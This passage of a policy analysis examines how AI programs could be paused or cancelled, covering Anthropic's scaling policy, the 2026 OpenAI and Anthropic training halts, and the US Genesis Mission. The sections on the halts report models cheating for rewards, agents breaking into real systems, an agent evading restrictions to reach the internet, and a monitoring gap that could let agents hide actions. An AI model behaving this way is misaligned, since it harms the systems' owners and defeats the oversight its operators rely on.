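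If the company may keep the building and can rent it to other customers for $2 billion over the remaining three years, the termination payment falls from $3 billion to $1 billion. The right to keep a facility is worth most when it has many other uses, as a data center does, and would have been worth little for the collider's tunnel, which had almost none. Partners can also limit their losses by paying in stages. Texas did this, and had paid $400 million of its promised $900 million when Congress cancelled the collider.

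Letting companies keep results after a cancellation is much more problematic for an AI program. A company that had helped train a model would value the right to keep using and improving it, perhaps more than any payment. But if the company kept that right, cancellation would only move the work from the government to the company. A rival that had been promised a halt would have good reason to object, and evaluators who had stopped the program because the model was dangerous would have achieved very little. The government could instead let companies keep their general research and their chips, and pay them to give up the models.

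For staff, the equivalent protection is a job to return to. The collider's history suggests that this attracts experienced people but also makes them easier to lose. The leaders of the design group could take part because universities were holding their posts, and they went back to those posts just as construction needed managers. An AI program that borrowed senior researchers on leave would probably face the same turnover.

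Younger staff would need something else, such as a year's salary if the program ended early. For 2,000 people at $500,000 each, this would cost $1 billion, or about 1 percent of the imagined program's yearly budget. It might also make the safety trigger work better, because researchers would otherwise know that reporting a dangerous result could put them and their colleagues out of work.

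## AI companies' pauses and pause pledges, 2023 to 2026

AI companies mostly decide for themselves when to stop, whereas wind developers and collider physicists had to guess whether a legislature would keep paying them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, promised in 2023 to pause if its safeguards fell behind. It withdrew the promise in 2026 and then paused some of its work anyway, as did its main competitor, OpenAI. Unlike states, companies can restart a training run after a week without asking voters or allies, but their record is the only direct evidence about stopping work on the most advanced AI.

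### Anthropic's promise

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), published in September 2023, consisted of if-then commitments. If a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would have to adopt stricter safeguards. The original wording, quoted in PC Gamer, "implicitly" required Anthropic to temporarily pause training if its models outran its safety procedures. This was a termination trigger that applied whatever competitors did.

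In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) credited the policy with pushing it to build better filters against weapons-related requests. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and California, New York and the European Union later began to require them. The companies' frameworks are some evidence that competitors respond to a promise of restraint with their own, although they may have had other reasons. Publishing a framework is also far easier than pausing, and Anthropic did not list a pause among the policy's effects.

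The trigger proved hard to apply. Anthropic's models eventually passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, and its results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic adopted the safeguards as a precaution, but thought its uncertainty gave it a weak case for asking others to act. The evaluators in the imagined law could face the same problem, and a rival that doubted their finding could point to the ambiguous evidence.

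Anthropic had also revised its conditions several times. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) shows that in October 2024 the company extended the interval between full evaluations from three months to as much as six. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new safety level before its models reached the level below. In May 2025, the month it first activated its third level of safeguards, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that level had to stop. Anthropic gave a technical reason for each change. But it wrote the conditions, judged whether its own models met them, and could rewrite them. It would owe nobody anything for changing its policy, unlike Schelling's house buyer, who could hold out because he would owe a third party $5,000 if he paid more.

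### Why Anthropic withdrew it

Version 3 of Anthropic's RSP, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed the unconditional promise. Anthropic argued that the danger from AI depends on what all developers do. It said that if one company paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the rest. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

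An Anthropic executive told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor. Semafor also quotes a board member who described the old approach as tying the company "to the mast". In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and weak regulation. It also doubted that any company could meet the policy's highest requirements alone. RAND had concluded in a report that protecting models against the most capable foreign intelligence services was not currently possible and would probably need government help.

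Anthropic claimed that pausing alone while competitors continued could leave the world less safe than not pausing. This goes further than Abraham and colleagues' model, in which a country that holds back alone merely gains no safety. Anthropic's claim requires the careful company to be a better influence on the race than whoever takes its place, which is hard for outsiders to check and convenient for Anthropic to believe.

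The newsletter Transformer titled its February article *The end of voluntary pauses*. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reported that many outsiders who followed Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some now considered any lab's safety commitments worthless. He asked why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic could not. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI researchers Williams and Freund called the new version the most significant update to the policy so far.

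### What Anthropic still promises

Version 3.4, in force since July 2026, still contains promises to delay, but they depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has built or is about to build a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
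- If there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it does.
- If a competitor adopts a much better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

The second promise resembles a reciprocal trigger. None of the three promises requires a delay when a competitor is close behind and careless, the situation Anthropic cited to justify the change. In the worked model's terms, Anthropic lowered q, the chance that it stops while a rival races, and kept some of p, the chance that it stops if the rival stops too.

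Under the first promise, a competitor that wanted Anthropic to stay paused would have an incentive to seem far behind, like the Taliban in quiet districts. Silence might not be enough, though, because Anthropic demands clear evidence. A competitor that wanted the pause to end would only have to catch up.

The threshold for "highly capable" is also high. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or if AI appears to have doubled the rate of AI progress. In Anthropic's example, if a year's normal progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power, a year at the doubled rate would be equivalent to an 81-fold increase. In July 2026 the company specified that AI would not meet the second criterion if it only offset a slowdown elsewhere and kept progress steady.

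Anthropic added in April that it might pause in other circumstances. Under its current policy, it "would strongly consider" doing so. The company can pause at any time but has promised to do so in only a few cases. Its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can propose further changes, which the board approves after consulting a trust that oversees the company's mission.

### The halts of 2026

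In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI startup, during a test of the agents' hacking skills. OpenAI then found evidence that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks without human help. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes what the company stopped, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the restart.

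The disclosure prompted Anthropic to investigate its own tests. It found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. The UK's AI Security Institute reported a separate incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the halts that followed and some earlier ones.

Several halts affected reinforcement learning (RL), the training stage in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Others affected pre-training, the earlier and more expensive stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data.

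| Company and date | What stopped | Cause | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | An RL run, which lost three days of training | The model was cheating to earn rewards | From a version saved before the cheating |
| Anthropic, April | Changes to RL tasks, for about a month | Flawed tasks were arriving faster than staff could check them | After a rebuild and new checks on repaired tasks |
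| OpenAI, July | Research use of leading models that could run code or reach the internet | Hugging Face attack | In stages, under new controls |
| OpenAI, July–August | RL on models meant for release, for two weeks | Hugging Face attack and Astra's possible abilities | After work on security and monitoring |
| OpenAI, until August 28 | The largest planned RL run | The same | Once new safety requirements were in place |
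| Anthropic, from about July 30 | Outside hacking tests, briefly internal ones, and higher-risk RL for several weeks | Unauthorized access during tests | Mostly by August 31 |
| OpenAI, September 20 | One training run, then all training and tool use for its most capable models | An agent reached the internet despite restrictions | October 1, except for the affected model |
| OpenAI, late September | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in tests | Unclear |
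| Anthropic, November | Pre-training of its next flagship model, for at least six weeks | Higher safety standards, with no incident | Planned for January |

Reuters (2026) reported the shelved release, citing the Wall Street Journal. According to IT Brief New Zealand, OpenAI had also earlier halted access to an internal model after the model kept looking for ways around its restrictions, then restored it for limited use with better monitoring.

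These were all partial halts. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs and product work continued during OpenAI's August pause. Smaller research projects also continued during Anthropic's November delay, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged they would make up for some of the lost time. A competitor should expect some of the halted progress to reappear afterward, as with the laboratory work that continued during the nuclear test moratorium.

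The halts also show that a company may stop without having promised to. Anthropic paused higher-risk training five months after dropping its pledge, and its account of the halt does not mention the RSP. In its September post on research that uses AI, OpenAI described its pause as acting on a general commitment to slow or stop work it could not safeguard. Both companies had practical reasons to stop, since a model that breaks into other people's computers is a danger to its owner. Each company learned of the danger from an incident, which was easier to interpret than a biology test. This supports the idea that a rival state could believe in a halt that serves the safety of the country ordering it, at least when something has visibly gone wrong.

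### What competitors could see

A halt can persuade a competitor to slow down only if the competitor knows about it in time. OpenAI announced its two-week pause on August 18, apparently after it had ended. Anthropic disclosed its own on August 31, when most of the work had resumed. OpenAI announced its September pause while it was under way, but did not disclose until October 23 that it had restarted on October 1, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A competitor that had slowed down in response could have lost 22 days before learning that OpenAI was training again.

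Press accounts were also inexact about what had stopped and why. Nolan (2026), in Fortune, wrote that Anthropic had paused training of unreleased models, but the company said it had paused only its higher-risk training tasks. In the September case, Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, noted that the halt came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. But OpenAI's report, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, attributed the halt to the agent that reached the internet on September 20. OpenAI stopped that agent's run first and "subsequently" decided to pause the rest, so the 11-day figure it gave in ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* overstates how long the other work was idle.

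Outsiders could not fully check OpenAI's repairs either. On October 22, METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety evaluators, reported weaknesses in the company's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. METR and Redwood had at least been inside the company, while a foreign government would probably have to rely on their word, satellite images of data centers and its own spies.

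### Whether competitors took advantage

By mid-August, Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, thought the leading companies looked "sort of paused", like racing drivers behind a safety car. But drivers must slow down and may not overtake, while the AI companies had no formal agreement. Anthropic's halt overlapped with OpenAI's, but Anthropic was responding to its own incidents. It learned about a danger from OpenAI, which is a weaker form of influence than pausing because a competitor had paused.

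Other developers kept releasing models while OpenAI was holding back its largest run. Meta released Muse Glimmer on August 10, according to the Hindustan Times (2026), and Elon Musk's xAI released Grok 4.6 two days later, according to 9to5Mac (2026). The Chinese company DeepSeek released an experimental model on August 21, Bloomberg (2026) reported. During OpenAI's next pause, Google announced a new flagship model, Gemini 4 Argon, on September 30, according to 9to5Google (2026).

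These dates do not show that anyone exploited the halts. Developers train and test a model for months before releasing it, so most of the work on the August models must have come before OpenAI stopped. A company exploiting a halt would more likely move up its next training run or hire away frustrated researchers, and the effects might not be visible until 2027. The dates do weaken the claim that a visible halt leads others to stop, because nobody seems to have withheld a model in response to one.

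OpenAI did not visibly fall behind. It released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, and Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that its president, Greg Brockman, suggested the model might come to mark the arrival of AGI. But the release date is weak evidence that the pause did no harm, because the large run that restarted on August 28 was for future versions of Astra, and any harm from delaying it would appear in later models. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) said this might be the first public case of a leading lab slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns, so there are few earlier cases to compare.

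A competitor hoping to outlast OpenAI gained little from the company's pauses. The two main ones stopped reinforcement learning on its leading models for about 25 days in total, and each time OpenAI kept the staff and computers it needed to restart. A national program that lost its funding could not keep thousands of engineers on staff in the same way.

### Money and staff

OpenAI wrote that its new security requirements had come at "great cost" and delayed its research. Outside experts told Fortune that the computing used to investigate the Hugging Face attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, which is very little for a company of that size. The safeguards that came out of the pause may cost more. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power used for the monitored work, an expense that continues after training resumes.

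Investors did not seem to mind the halts. On September 29, two days before OpenAI restarted, Reuters reported, citing Bloomberg, that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. Anthropic went public on November 19 and raised $81.3 billion, the largest initial public offering in history, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Buyers in that offering could have known about the summer halts, though Amodei did not publish his account of the pre-training delay until eleven days later.

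Anthropic's shares then rose 16 percent on the day he published it. UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, the Chinese edition of the same article, reports that a broker began covering the stock that day with a positive rating and that it joined an MSCI index, which obliges some funds to buy. The shares had also been recovering from a fall below their offer price. Any of these could explain the rise, and the price might have risen further without the delay. Semafor's Reed Albergotti argues that slowing down could please investors, because each new model costs more than the last and they would see a clearer path to profit if spending eased. Yahoo Finance noted that if the delay ran past January, its effects might show in the second half of 2027.

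The evidence about staff goes against the prediction that making a program easy to stop drives researchers away. Shortly before Thanksgiving, Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their most powerful internal models were no longer safe to release, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned because the work was going too fast and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives.

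Still, a resignation and some anonymous complaints do not measure recruitment, and people who preferred a faster company may have left quietly. The companies also protected their employees from the consequences of stopping. In the spring Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work, and set conditions each team had to meet before returning to its old job. In November it was moving more than 100 others to safety and security teams, in addition to dozens already moved. A national AI program could do the same if its law let it keep spending its budget on safety work after a halt.

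### Calls to slow down together

In July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research might speed up progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. They also wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing AI development, but did not ask anyone to pause yet.

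The letter had 1,134 signatories when Stan (2026) reported on it in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and later had 1,171. They included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the letter helped establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. Restraint in a trust dilemma depends on that kind of shared expectation. Schulman also wanted the labs to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

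In his September 12 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries. Within nine hours the four biggest AI labs had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to admit evaluators, and Musk posted "Dario is right" (Yeni Şafak, 2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the general direction. A few days later, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat).

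Endorsing a slower pace did not commit anyone to a date or an amount. Reuters reported that Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, ten days after the essay. Google's new flagship followed a week later. The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on September 29. By the end of November there were no new laws or real enforcement, according to *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article reprinted by Ya Libnan.

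Amodei announced the delay to Anthropic's next flagship model in a second essay on November 30. Anthropic had already called for coordinated pacing on August 31, in the post that disclosed its summer halts, but most of the halted work had resumed by then. The new delay was still under way and no incident had forced it, so it comes closer to the small, unconditional first step in Osgood's GRIT. Altman and Brockman replied the same day with a proposal to limit how far AI may exceed human intelligence, under which each company would prove its safeguards before crossing the next threshold. Neither UA.News nor Ya Libnan reports a matching delay at OpenAI or any other company. Three days of coverage is too little to judge by, and a competitor that wanted to respond would probably wait to see whether Anthropic kept its word until January.

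Amodei now wants Congress to impose the restraint, since "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". Under his proposal, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly stronger model to develop the next one, and a regulator could extend the wait. Safety work would be partly exempt. The waiting period works like a milestone review, except that capability work stops by default until the wait ends. It would also bind every company near the frontier at once, which would remove Anthropic's objection to pausing alone, at least within the United States.

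David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls the proposal regulatory capture, because large labs could absorb the fixed costs of compliance while small developers could not. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells chips to the industry, does not think the industry needs to slow down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei claims without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If good engineering is not enough to make these systems safe, a delay of six weeks or 90 days would do little except postpone the problem.

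An agreement among the companies to slow down would face obstacles even if they all wanted it. OpenAI proposed to measure progress with perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text, but Pachocki admitted that labs calculate it differently, which makes results hard to compare. Such an agreement may also break antitrust law, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether it would be legal. Antitrust law would not prevent two states from agreeing to halt their AI programs, just as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate missiles under the INF Treaty. The companies' failure to match one another's pauses therefore probably makes mutual restraint look somewhat harder than it would be for states.

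## The American national AI effort: how easily it could be stopped, and how China reads it

OpenAI and Anthropic could halt training in 2026 because their managers had the authority to do so. The American government's AI work depends on decisions almost as simple. Congress has passed nothing like the imagined law, which would provide $100 billion a year and include an end date and a safety trigger. Apart from military spending, the national effort in December 2026 consisted mainly of a research program at the Department of Energy, a voluntary accord with AI companies, and a temporary White House task force. President Trump set up all three without a vote in Congress.

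### The Genesis Mission

Trump launched the Genesis Mission with an executive order on November 24, 2025. The Department of Energy leads the program, which connects federal supercomputers, laboratories and data with AI models. Hendrix (2025) reported in *Trump Executive Order Launches AI ‘Genesis Mission’* that the administration called it "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". Trump wrote in the White House's *Executive Order 14363* (2025) that America was "in a race for global technology dominance" in AI.

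ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* (2026) lists work on fusion devices, underground heat reservoirs, enzyme design and particle accelerators. None of these projects aims to build AGI. A foreign analyst who read only the order could easily think that the United States had started the program the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission asked for in 2024, but one who read the list of grants would see a science program.

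The order cites no particular statute, only the president's general authority under the Constitution and the laws. Any later president could revoke it with another order. Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI in January 2025, less than 15 months after it was issued. Under Biden's order, companies had to give the government the results of safety tests on large models, a requirement that Hastings-Woodhouse describes as the only binding federal rule aimed specifically at the development of the most advanced AI.

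Judging by the headings in Lexaris' *Launching the Genesis Mission*, none of the Genesis order's seven sections deals with ending the program. One covers evaluation. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Executive Order Establishes “Genesis Mission” to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, the department must send the president an annual report covering, among other things, the state of the computing platform and research partners' progress in joining it. The report falls short of a milestone review because nobody has to decide whether the work continues.

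A shortage of money threatens the program more immediately than revocation does. About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion, and companies another $2.5 billion in forms such as computing time and access to their models, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. But both chambers of Congress refused the White House's request for $1.2 billion for an AI and quantum office in the department. The Senate's appropriations committee then proposed a ceiling of about $468 million for Genesis work, divided among three offices. That ceiling is less than half of 1 percent of the imagined program's yearly budget.

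Republicans controlled both chambers at the time, so the president's own party turned him down. The Senate draft suggests that lawmakers objected more to the size of the request, or to the new office, than to the research. Even so, Darío Gil, the program's director, told FedScoop that the program was "a decade-long endeavor" that could not reach its intended scale unless Congress adopted it as its own. The decade after the launch includes two presidential elections, five congressional elections and about ten annual budgets.

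In the meantime, the department was spending at 2026 levels under a stopgap law due to expire on December 11. If Congress cannot agree on a budget but keeps passing stopgaps, Genesis keeps running at last year's level, which is the opposite of what the imagined law's sunset would do.

Genesis would also be hard to end completely. Black Engineer's *Genesis Mission highlights research advancements* reports that 300 teams in all 50 states are working on 33 projects, so every senator has constituents who would lose money if it ended, whereas the Super Collider was in one state. Revoking the order would probably leave most of the laboratories, supercomputers and grants in place under other names, since the department had laboratories and supercomputers long before it. To confirm that Genesis had stopped, a rival would have to check 15 agencies' budgets.

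### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord at the White House. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, the companies agreed to set voluntary standards and to work with "independent auditors", who would assess whether AI systems do what their designers intended. They also promised to work to keep their AI tools from breaking into computer systems. None of these promises requires a company to slow down.

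No statute backs the accord, so a company could stop complying and a later president could ignore it. In Curi (2026), *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office, and other officials argue that it still has force because outside audits and direct reports to company boards have severe consequences under securities law, comparable to government oversight. Presumably they mean that a company that hid a bad audit from its shareholders could face lawsuits. But these lawsuits depend on shareholders having been misled, so a company that openly reported a dangerous model and kept training it might be safe from them.

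The same day, Trump signed an order that replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government usage. The Super Intelligence Force he announced on social media five days later is therefore a task force on AI in general, not a project to build the superintelligence that Katzke and Futerman fear, though its name could mislead a foreign reader.

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the Force, and Kupor is one of three vice chairs. Its charter calls for a report on the risks of AI, including threats to cybersecurity and civil liberties, and on the consequences of excessive regulation. The Hindustan Times reported that the members will also consider whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches.

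The Force's charter limits it to 120 days, but Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, can extend it or move its functions to another agency, according to N1's *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"*, a Croatian report on a copy of the charter that Politico obtained. The 120 days began when the members adopted the charter on October 15, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, so they end on February 12, 2027. The Force's expiry would not stop any AI work, because the Force only gives advice.

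The administration can also rearrange such bodies without ending what they do. *The Task Force Is Real* (White Rabbit Report, 2026) describes a Justice Department memo that merged an AI litigation task force, created in January, into a new Super Intelligence Task Force. The source is a little-known newsletter and should be treated with some caution, but if it is right, the older group lasted about ten months and its lawsuits passed to its successor.

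| | Legal basis | Money | End date or review | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission | Executive order | More than $5 billion from agencies and $2.5 billion from companies; 2027 funding undecided | No end date; annual report to the president | Any president, by order; Congress, by withholding money |
| White House accord | Voluntary agreement | No program budget | None in the reported terms | Any company, by ignoring its own promises |
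| Super Intelligence Force | White House charter | Existing officials do the work | 120 days, unless extended | The president or his chief of staff |

### What the midterm elections changed

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. The day after the election, Myers (2026) reported in *Cancellations, investigations, and even impeachment could be ahead under Democratic Congress* that administration projects such as Autonomous Warfare Command could crumble without funding.

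The risk is greatest for projects that the administration planned to pay for without Democratic votes. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) explains that Congress would consider $1.1 trillion of the Pentagon's 2027 request in the ordinary way, and Republicans would pass another $350 billion in a party-line bill. The $350 billion included $53.6 billion for the Drone Dominance initiative, more than 100 times the Senate's ceiling for Genesis, though some of that would pay for aircraft and factories rather than AI.

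The new majority can refuse this money and so interrupt what the president starts. It can't easily forbid him from doing what he wants, because it lacks the votes to override a veto, as Boudreaux points out in *Democrats to challenge Pentagon's $1.5T budget request, aim for under $1T*. A law that guaranteed long-term money, or set out when the government must stop, would need the support of both Congress and the president. The next two years are therefore likely to be awkward for anyone who wants a durable AI program.

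The elections need not weaken the national effort. The Hindustan Times reported that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, criticized the Force for lacking a durable strategy authorized by Congress. Her colleague Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce concrete protections or serve as public relations. Both wanted something firmer than executive action, so a Democratic Congress might prefer to put an AI program into law rather than abolish it.

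Kupor objects to legislation on other grounds. He told Curi that the worst thing the government could do would be to assume "a static set of knowledge" and build rules on it that later had unintended consequences. Anthropic's experience partly supports him, since the company had to revise its own safety conditions several times in under three years. But a statute can create a body to set and revise the technical thresholds, as Hastings-Woodhouse proposes. Clayton himself has pointed to how the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve manage risk, and both were created by statute.

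### A program that might end by accident

The Genesis Mission is easy to interrupt, though not by design. It could lose its budget because of a dispute over the deficit, a quarrel about Iran or a new president's dislike of his predecessor's projects. The order describes no finding that would make the government stop and contains no offer to stop if China does.

The difference matters for the worked model. Suppose a much larger program faced a budget fight every year, with a 15 percent chance of losing its funding each time. The chance of it ending within three years would be about 39 percent. In the model, a rival hoping to outlast the program keeps racing if the chance of cancellation at each yearly decision is above 10 percent, so it would keep racing here.

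A rival in a trust dilemma would hold back only if it saw more than a 50 percent chance that the government would do the same. Budget fights go on whatever the rival does, so its restraint would not raise that chance above 39 percent, and it would race too. The program would have encouraged the other kind of rival without reassuring this one. To reassure it, the program's yearly chance of losing its funding would have to exceed about 21 percent, and few companies would build a data center for a program that likely to be cut.

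An accidental end also gives the rival little reason to expect the program to stay closed. The next Congress might restore the funding, and a rival that had slowed down in the meantime would have given up progress for nothing. If evaluators had instead stopped the program under a published rule, the rival would know what problem the government had to solve before restarting and could watch for signs of a solution.

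Trump has called fears about AI a "hoax" and has made clear that he ranks outpacing China above the public's concerns, according to CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026). Kupor told Curi that the Force is under explicit orders from the president that innovation cannot be bottlenecked, and that "we need to win". These statements are a kind of tied-hands signal, since Trump would look weak if he stopped. But they bind only him, and only until January 2029. They also make it harder to believe that his government would halt for a safety reason or as part of a bargain.

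Officials in Beijing therefore hear that the United States will never slow down, and can see from the budget that some of its programs may not be funded next year. Neither message gives them a reason for restraint. Members of the Force also disagree. Curi reports that Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent have quietly encouraged some oversight, including voluntary Commerce Department reviews of new models, which companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have gone through. Emil Michael of the Pentagon and David Sacks are wary of anything that might slow development. A shift in who has the president's attention could change the policy faster than any vote.

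### Two designs for a larger program

The commission's 2024 recommendation would remove much of the effort's unintended fragility. The commission asked Congress to fund a "program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI and to give the government broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies. Long contracts give opponents fewer chances to cut off the money and can make quitting more expensive.

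China would probably see the recommended program as hard to outlast, which fits Wickelgren's findings on long contracts. But the recommendation set no conditions for stopping, and its stated purpose was to race. The program matches the hard-to-cancel one in the worked model, which discouraged a rival that was waiting but left every other rival racing. Congress had not adopted the recommendation by the end of 2026, and Genesis, with its small grants and yearly budgets, is much smaller than the recommended program.

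Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a similar project with added ways to stop it. Congress would give the project's board of technical experts legal power to approve or reject major decisions, such as training a new model or giving a system wider permissions. Work would stop at each checkpoint unless someone made a convincing case for continuing, whereas NATO's default is to go ahead.

To give the board early warning, technical teams would report to it and to the project's other leaders regularly, perhaps every quarter, and also whenever they increased computing power by a set amount or saw a model show an ability on a list of worrying ones. The threshold for a report would be well below the threshold for a halt, so that the leaders had time to react. For emergencies, she suggests a channel modeled on the American government's CRITIC system for urgent intelligence. In its first year, that system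 cut the time such intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

She also wants staff who disagree with a decision to be able to challenge it anonymously through a representative, and a separate team to estimate the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint. These arrangements would address one weakness of the imagined law by making it harder for leaders to ignore a safety trigger. They would do less to show a foreign government that the trigger works, because the reports would describe the most secret parts of an American military advantage and the project would almost certainly classify them.

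A Chinese official could learn from the statute that the board had the power to refuse, but not how close the project was to a threshold or whether the board had ever refused anything. He might learn some of this if the law required the board to announce each refusal, without giving the technical reasons. The proposed geopolitics division, which would plan for the discovery of unacceptable risks, could also prepare what the government would tell China if such risks were found.

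The design's safety checks would also give little comfort to a rival that feared a successful American project more than a failed one, for the reasons Patell and Guest give about states that become overwhelmingly strong. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should create such a project, but she writes that stopping authoritarian states from using powerful AI to dominate the world should be a key American priority, and she expects the project to aim to develop it before its adversaries. Her project would stop if it were dangerous to Americans, whatever China did, and would otherwise continue.

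### What China has said and planned

The best evidence on how China reads the American effort is public speeches and plans, which show what Chinese leaders want other governments to hear and only indirectly what they believe.

On July 26, 2025, three days after the White House published its AI Action Plan, Premier Li Qiang told a conference in Shanghai that AI risked becoming an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. He proposed an international AI cooperation organization. A government that wanted mutual restraint might say this, but so might one that was behind and wanted access to American chips. Yoder's point about unclear motives applies to both countries, since American officials have as much trouble interpreting China's offers as Chinese officials have interpreting a sunset clause.

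China's AI plans extend further into the future than any in Washington. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set a goal for the country to become the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" guidelines of August 2025 set targets for 2027, 2030 and 2035. Most of these targets concern the use of AI, such as raising adoption of smart devices and AI agents above 70 percent by 2027 and above 90 percent by 2030. The United States will have a new president before 2030 and will hold another presidential election before 2035.

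China's long horizon might make it better at outlasting an American program, since it would only have to follow its existing plan to develop AI through 2035. CERN was in a similar position when Congress canceled the Super Collider. But China's leaders can drop a target without a public vote, so the dates are better evidence of ambition than of what the government would do under pressure. The plans also contain no published conditions for stopping, so American officials face the same uncertainty they create for others.

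The emphasis on use fits the view of Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They worry that American talk of a race could change this, citing the commission's recommendation and Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They recommend that the United States improve AI safety both on its own and with others. If they are right about China, the United States has little to lose by making its program easy to cancel, because no determined rival is waiting for it to end.

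Their assessment is three scholars' judgment of a government that keeps much of its planning secret, and the word "yet" limits it to the present. It would quickly become outdated if China's leaders came to expect a decisive advantage from AI. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise, so two governments can draw different conclusions from the same program about who is ahead. A Chinese analyst could overestimate Genesis because of the Manhattan Project comparison, or dismiss it because of the Senate's figure.

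The United States has never enacted a sunset clause or a reciprocal trigger for an AI program, so how Chinese officials would react to one is conjecture. Officials who already distrust Washington would probably see an expiry date as a domestic budget device, while those looking for a deal would probably see it as an opening to negotiate. Which group would win the argument is unknown.

The two governments have had a way to question each other directly since September, when the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping. Axios reported that another exchange was due by November. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune. After a year in which American AI agents broke into other organizations' computers, an incident channel could help each side tell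 an accident from an attack, but explaining an incident doesn't commit either government to stopping anything.

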